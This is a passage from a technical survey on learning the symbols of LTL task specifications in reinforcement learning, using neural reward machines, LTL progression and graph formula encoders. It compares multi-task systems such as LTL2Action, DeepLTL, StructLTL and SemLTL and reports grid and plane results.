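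The same argument would greatly shorten the episodes needed for the guarantee of Xu and colleagues. Their proof requires at least 2^(|S|+1) · (u + 1) − 1 steps per episode, which is more than 10³³ for their 108-cell office grid and a three-state machine. Cutting out repeats reduces this to 108 × 3² = 972, just under the 1,000 steps they used.

In practice, much shorter histories can be enough. For the task of patrolling four rooms in order on a 4-by-4 grid, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but histories of length 6 left only six machines. These were the same machine with its three non-initial states named in the 3! = 6 possible ways.

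However, behaviour does not always reveal the task. In another example, a robot had to stack blocks in one configuration and then another, while avoiding a third. More than 1,000 four-state machines fitted its behaviour. Whatever it did, the robot earned 1 at every step after success and 0 at every step after failure, so it acted at random in both cases. The solver therefore could not distinguish success from failure, and a three-state machine also fitted.

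The 2026 method also has to learn the labelling function. On the patrol task, Shehab and colleagues found 36 solutions from histories of length 9. These were again the true answer under different names, with six ways to order the machine states and six ways to order the symbols. This is the clearest demonstration here that one can recover both an automaton and its symbols from unlabelled states, but the solver had the expert's exact action probabilities and the environment's dynamics.

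The computing resources required rise steeply with the length of the histories. At length 9, about 414 million pairs of histories with different behaviour took up almost 25 gigabytes. A more selective version starts with short histories and queries pairs on which roughly half the remaining candidates disagree with the other half, so each answer can rule out many candidates. It reached length 13 with 292,000 pairs and took about half the time. In almost 97 percent of trials, only the 36 correct solutions remained. Both tasks used grids of 16 cells, and the labelling function assigned a symbol to each cell separately, so it could not label a picture it had not seen.

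## Sharing one symbol grounder across many tasks

An agent trained on one task learns one policy, and its grounder learns only the symbols that task distinguishes. Pannacci and colleagues instead train one grounder and one policy on thousands of LTL formulas. They aim for zero-shot generalization, where the agent can carry out a formula it has never seen, from images and without further training. The new formula has to use the same symbols, and the environment has to look and behave as it did during training.

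### One frozen machine per formula

Each episode starts with a formula from the training set. The agent knows the formula but not the labelling function. It receives +1 for satisfying the formula, −1 for making it impossible to satisfy, and 0 at all other steps. The system stores the episode's images and rewards with the formula.

To train the grounder, the system draws a batch of stored episodes and sets up a neural reward machine for each, with frozen matrices that encode that episode's formula. All the machines share one grounder, so the gradients from backpropagation through time add up across episodes and update the same weights.

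Episodes without rewards usually teach the grounder little and can reinforce wrong readings, so Pannacci and colleagues keep an episode only if it contains a nonzero reward, or if the grounder's symbols wrongly implied that the agent had satisfied or violated the formula. In the second case, the environment's rewards are all zero, so at least one symbol that led to that conclusion must be wrong.

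### Why several formulas identify more symbols

A reasoning shortcut survives training on several formulas only if it preserves the rewards of all of them. Marconato and colleagues describe multi-task training as training on a single task whose rules are the conjunction of the separate tasks' rules.

Take the alphabet of five symbols, a to e, and the tasks "visit a and b" and "visit b and c". Each task alone allows 54 renamings and identifies no symbol:

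- "Visit a and b" lets a and b swap, and lets c, d and e each become any of c, d and e.
- "Visit b and c" lets b and c swap, and lets a, d and e each become any of a, d and e.

Under the first task, a can only become a or b, and under the second it can only become a, d or e, so it must stay a. Likewise, b must stay b and c must stay c. But d and e can each still become d or e, which leaves four renamings. Adding the task "visit c and d" leaves only the correct renaming, even though none of the three tasks requires visiting symbols in a particular order.

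Other combinations help less. Combining "visit a and b" with "visit c and d" also leaves four renamings, but it identifies only e, because a and b can still be swapped, and so can c and d. Adding more tasks doesn't rule out a swap if every task treats the two symbols alike.

In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a network trains on pictures of two digit pairs, (4, 5) and (3, 2). If it has to predict each pair's sum and whether the first digit is larger, it can read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 without making an error. They recommend the product as a better second task. The sum and product together determine which two digits are in each pair but not their order, so with only these two pairs the network could still swap 4 and 5, although Marconato and colleagues say that only the correct reading remains. Adding a pair such as (5, 3) would rule out that swap. In the experiments in *Not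 All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), learning addition and multiplication together gave every tested method very accurate digit concepts.

Pannacci and colleagues generate their formulas at random, so the formulas are very unlikely to all treat two symbols alike. Some are also very short. If the task is just "reach *a*", the episode ends with +1 the first time the agent gets there, so the last image shows *a* and no earlier image does. This is almost as informative as a labelled picture. If the lengths are drawn uniformly, about one in 20 of the ordered formulas on the grid has a single step. Short formulas may therefore explain much of why the grounder can learn from sparse rewards here, even though sparse rewards weakened NRMs trained on a single task.

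The remedy requires the correct outcome for every task, as Marconato and colleagues also point out. In a simulator, the program that computes the rewards can supply these outcomes because it has access to the true symbols, even though the agent does not. Outside a simulator, a person or a sensor would have to determine when each of many formulas had been satisfied or violated.

### Rewriting the formula at each step

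With many tasks, the policy receives an encoding of the formula that remains to be satisfied. It can't use the state distribution that a single-task NRM provides, because machine states mean different things in different automata. State 1 might mean "waiting for the door" in one task and "waiting for the egg" in another, and the number of states also varies.

LTL progression computes this remaining formula. Given the current symbol, it applies these rules:

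- A symbol in the formula becomes "true" if it is the current one and "false" otherwise.
- "And", "or" and "not" stay in place, and the rules apply to each of their parts.
- F φ becomes (φ after progression) ∨ F φ.
- φ U ψ becomes (ψ after progression) ∨ ((φ after progression) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Suppose the agent in the running example, F(a ∧ F b), reaches the pickaxe (a). Inside the brackets, a becomes "true" and F b stays the same, so the result is F b ∨ F(a ∧ F b). Any sequence that satisfies the second part also satisfies the first, so the formula simplifies to F b. When the agent then reaches the door (b), F b becomes "true" and the task is complete. The formulas F(a ∧ F b), F b and "true" correspond to machine states 0, 1 and 2. In a task with a prohibition, such as ¬lava U a, stepping on lava turns the formula into "false".

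*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) used progression to train a policy on many formulas with known symbols. It proves that an agent needs only the current environment state and the remaining formula to do as well as one that remembers the whole episode. This result is the multi-task version of the argument for pairing the environment state with the machine state.

Progression also avoids building an automaton when the agent acts, because it writes out only the formula the agent has currently reached. The training formulas on the grid combine up to four sequences of up to five steps, which gives at most 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations of progress. Some test formulas combine 12 sequences, which raises the limit to 6¹², or about 2.2 billion. Many of these combinations can't occur because the sequences share symbols, but an automaton could still be very large. Only the grounder's training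 needs the 10,000 precompiled automata.

### Encoding the formula and choosing an action

A graph neural network converts the remaining formula's syntax tree, which has one node for each operator and symbol, into a vector. In the tree for F(a ∧ F b), the root is the outer F, and its child is ∧. The children of ∧ are a and the inner F, whose child is b.

Each node starts with a one-hot vector for its operator or symbol. At every round, it combines its own vector with those of the nodes directly below it:

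x_v ← σ( Σᵣ Σᵤ W_r x_u / nᵣ(v) ).

Here r is the type of connection, u ranges over the nodes connected to v by that type, nᵣ(v) is the number of those nodes, W_r is a learned matrix, and σ is a nonlinear function. The four types are a node's connection to itself, the branch of an operator with one argument, and the left and right branches of an operator with two. Separate matrices for left and right let the network distinguish "a until b" from "b until a". Information from b takes three rounds to reach the root, whose final vector encodes the whole formula.

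At run time, one step of the system of Pannacci and colleagues goes as follows:

1. The grounder assigns probabilities to the symbols in the current image, and the system picks the most probable one.
2. Progression rewrites the formula using that symbol.
3. The graph network encodes the rewritten formula, while a separate network extracts features from the image.
4. The policy receives both and chooses an action.

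The graph network learns to interpret formulas before the agent enters the environment. Vaezipoor and colleagues designed LTLBootcamp, a training task with no map, for this purpose. Each action makes one symbol true, and the agent must complete the formula in as few actions as possible. Pannacci and colleagues pretrain the graph network this way for 10 million steps and then freeze it. In tests with known symbols, freezing it worked better than continuing to train it, perhaps because gradients from the untrained policy partly undid the pretraining. Some agents without pretraining had still not learned the avoidance tasks after 20 million steps, whereas all the agents with it were close to their final performance within 5 million.

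### The cost of choosing one symbol

Like any tracker that uses only the most likely label, this system discards the grounder's uncertainty. If the grounder gives an image of an empty cell a 51 percent probability of showing the pickaxe, F(a ∧ F b) becomes F b, and no later image can undo the mistake. The agent goes to the door and receives no reward. Its remaining formula is then "true", which gives it no reason to go back.

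Failing to recognise a pickaxe does less damage, because the formula stays the same and the agent can try again. In avoidance tasks, false detections and missed ones are both worse. If the grounder reports lava that isn't there, the formula becomes "false" even though the task can still be completed, and if it fails to recognise real lava, the formula doesn't show that the task has failed.

The system could instead keep a probability for each possible remaining formula, as an NRM does for each automaton state. The policy would then need a way to combine the formulas' encodings, and the number of formulas to track could become large. If the grounder is nearly always right, the simpler method works almost as well.

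### The two comparisons

Pannacci and colleagues compare their system with two others. The first is LTL2Action using the true symbols, and this comparison indicates how much performance their system loses by using a learned grounder. The second is the only earlier multi-task method they know of that does not need the true symbols.

*Encoding formulas as deep networks* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) uses one small recurrent network for each operator and each symbol, and connects them in the shape of the formula's syntax tree. Every use of "eventually" shares the same weights, in all formulas. At each step, each network passes its previous memory down to the networks below it and its new memory up to the one above, and the root's memory determines the action. The network for "gem" is trained without labels for gems, but it has to learn something useful about them to work in many different formulas.

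In a simplified Minecraft world, Kuo and colleagues' agent satisfied 73 percent of its 4,000 training formulas and 67 percent of new ones of similar length. On formulas about twice as long, it satisfied 57 percent, compared with 31 percent for an agent that was not given the formula. Kuo and colleagues helped their agent learn by starting training with short formulas and using rewards from an automaton, which included small rewards for permitted moves.

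Because this method has no explicit record of progress, its recurrent networks have to remember what the agent has done. Vaezipoor and colleagues tested how much such a record matters when the symbols are known. They used a recurrent network that read the formula but did not rewrite it through progression. On avoidance tasks, this network scored 0.32, compared with 0.89 for a similar network with progression and 0.98 for a graph network with progression. With sequences up to twice as long as in training, the three scored −0.03, 0.42 and 0.98.

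### Results on the grid and the plane

The grid has 7 by 7 cells and five items, each in two places. Unlike in the 2024 experiments, the layout is random in every episode. However, each image is centred on the agent's cell, so the part of the image that determines the symbol is always in the same place. The second environment, FlatWorld, is the plane with coloured zones, which are also in random positions.

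Ordered tasks consist of one or more sequences to complete in parallel. Avoidance tasks add an item that the agent must not touch before finishing the task. All agents were trained with PPO. The table gives the average total reward over five seeds with 1,000 episodes each. An ordered task can't fail permanently, so its average reward is the success rate. For avoidance tasks, the average reward is the success rate minus the failure rate.

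| Environment and task | Learned grounder | Kuo and colleagues' method | True symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordered | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| – longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| – more sequences | 1.000 | 0.842 | 1.000 |
| Grid, avoidance | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| – longer sequences | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| – more sequences | 0.962 | −0.012 | 0.964 |
| Plane, ordered | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
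| – longer sequences | 0.991 | 0.805 | 0.998 |
| – more sequences | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| Plane, avoidance | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |
| – longer sequences | −0.207 | −0.250 | −0.175 |
| – more sequences | −0.185 | −0.299 | −0.152 |

On the grid, the grounder converged within 1 million steps, only 5 percent of a training run. The agent, trained on sequences of at most five items, could then complete sequences of 15. The grounder converged faster on avoidance tasks, where both failures and successes produce a reward. Pannacci and colleagues measured the grounder's accuracy against the true symbols. A grounder that had swapped two items would have scored badly on this measure, so the results are direct evidence that training on many formulas removed the shortcuts.

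The older method did reasonably well on the basic ordered tasks, but judging by the discounted rewards, its successes took the equivalent of about 28 steps, compared with 12 for the new system. The new system also has progression, a graph network and 10 million steps of practice with formulas, so the gap between the two methods does not measure the value of NRMs alone. The comparison with true symbols is cleaner because only the grounder differs.

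On the plane, the grounder exceeded 95 percent accuracy on the ordered tasks but didn't reach 100, because it is hard to see whether the agent is just inside or just outside a zone. The agent still did nearly as well as with true symbols. Errors at the edge of a zone may be fairly harmless, since the grounder soon gets a clearer image if the agent keeps moving inward. The largest drop, from 0.983 to 0.930, came when the agent had to complete two sequences after training on only one at a time.

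All three methods failed on the plane's avoidance tasks, even though the learned grounder again passed 95 percent accuracy. Even the agent with true symbols scored no better than 0.002. The system with the learned grounder scored near zero, but its discounted rewards imply that it violated the formula in at least 6 percent of episodes and satisfied it in at least 5 percent.

Wrong symbols can't be the main cause of the failure, because perfect symbols didn't help. The grounder still learned from the experience of an agent that never mastered the tasks, since it needs episodes with informative outcomes, not necessarily successful ones. Pannacci and colleagues suggest rewarding partial progress and starting with easier formulas. Both could help the policy without any change to the grounder.

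### Other ways to describe the task to the policy

The policy could also receive only the next symbol to reach, which makes learning easier but can lead to dead ends. Vaezipoor and colleagues built a grid with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but the red square is in one room and the green square is in the other. An agent told only to reach blue can't know which room to enter, so it fails half the tasks of the form "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". An agent that sees the whole formula can solve all of them.

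*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) describes the task by a path through its automaton. Each step lists the symbols that would advance the automaton along the path and those that would take it off the path. For "pickaxe, then door, avoiding lava", the path is "reach pickaxe, avoid lava", then "reach door, avoid lava". A recurrent network encodes the path from end to start, so that the most urgent step comes last. If several paths lead to success, the agent follows the one with the highest predicted reward. For example, it can choose a yellow zone over a green one if the route to green passes too close to a forbidden zone.

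The method also handles tasks that never end, such as alternating between two zones forever, for which progression never reaches "true". On 16 complex formulas that do end, DeepLTL succeeded in 86 to 100 percent of episodes, compared with 7 to 100 percent for LTL2Action.

When several propositions can hold at once, the lists in DeepLTL become long. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri et al., 2026) replaces each list with a short logical condition. For example, "a and not c" covers four different combinations of four propositions. The paper tests its system, StructLTL, in a simulated warehouse on conditions that join three propositions, after training on at most two. StructLTL succeeded in 77 to 97 percent of episodes and DeepLTL in 4 to 78 percent. The advantage would probably be smaller if exactly one symbol held per step, as NRMs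 assume, because the lists would be much shorter.

DeepLTL and StructLTL have to build the whole automaton and search its paths before acting. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a translation that labels each automaton state with the formulas that remain to be satisfied. Its system, SemLTL, builds a state only when the agent reaches it and computes the policy's input directly from the labels.

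One of these inputs is "trueness", the fraction of possible assignments that make the formula true when each remaining temporal requirement is treated as an independent yes-or-no variable. The formula F a ∧ F b ("visit a and b") is true for one assignment in four, so its trueness is 0.25. After the agent reaches a, only F b is left and the trueness is 0.5. The policy receives the change that each symbol would cause, which at the start is +0.25 for a or b and 0 for the others. A second set of inputs indicates which symbols will matter after the next one, so the agent can plan beyond the current step.

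On one family of grid tasks whose automata had 1,072 states on average, SemLTL succeeded in 91 percent of episodes and built about seven states per task. LTL2Action succeeded in 12 percent, and DeepLTL failed to produce a single action within ten minutes. For tasks that end, SemLTL and LTL2Action track the same remaining formula, so the difference comes from how they encode it. Pannacci and colleagues use the LTL2Action encoder, so their results with true symbols are not an upper limit on what a multi-task agent could achieve. A better encoder might help with the longer avoidance tasks on the grid, where the agent scored only 0.745 even with true symbols.

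The systems differ in what they need in order to act:

| System | What describes the task to the policy | Whole automaton needed to act | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | Networks connected like the formula | No | Learned implicitly |
| LTL2Action | Graph encoding of the remaining formula | No | Given |
| Pannacci and colleagues | Graph encoding of the remaining formula | No | Learned with NRMs |
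| DeepLTL | Sequence of symbols to reach and avoid | Yes | Given |
| StructLTL | Sequence of logical conditions | Yes | Given |
| SemLTL | Numerical features of the remaining formulas | No | Given |

The three newest encoders all assume a correct labelling function, and Abate and colleagues name unknown labelling functions as future work. Pannacci and colleagues say their grounder could work with any encoding of task progress that transfers between tasks. SemLTL looks like the easiest encoder to combine with it, since it also rewrites formulas one symbol at a time. DeepLTL and StructLTL would need more changes because they train on randomly generated sequences instead of formulas and use the true symbols to determine when the agent has completed a sequence.

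Training the grounder still requires an automaton for every formula. Pannacci and colleagues hope to remove this requirement with the kind of fuzzy logic that Andreoni and colleagues use. That method works only on finished sequences, but this may not matter here, because the agent tracks its progress without the NRM and any nonzero reward comes at the end of an episode. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiments, the fuzzy method recovered symbols more accurately than automaton-based methods when both the formulas and the sequences were long. All the methods became less accurate as the number of symbol classes rose from two to eight, so a grounder for many more than five items could be harder to train with either approach.
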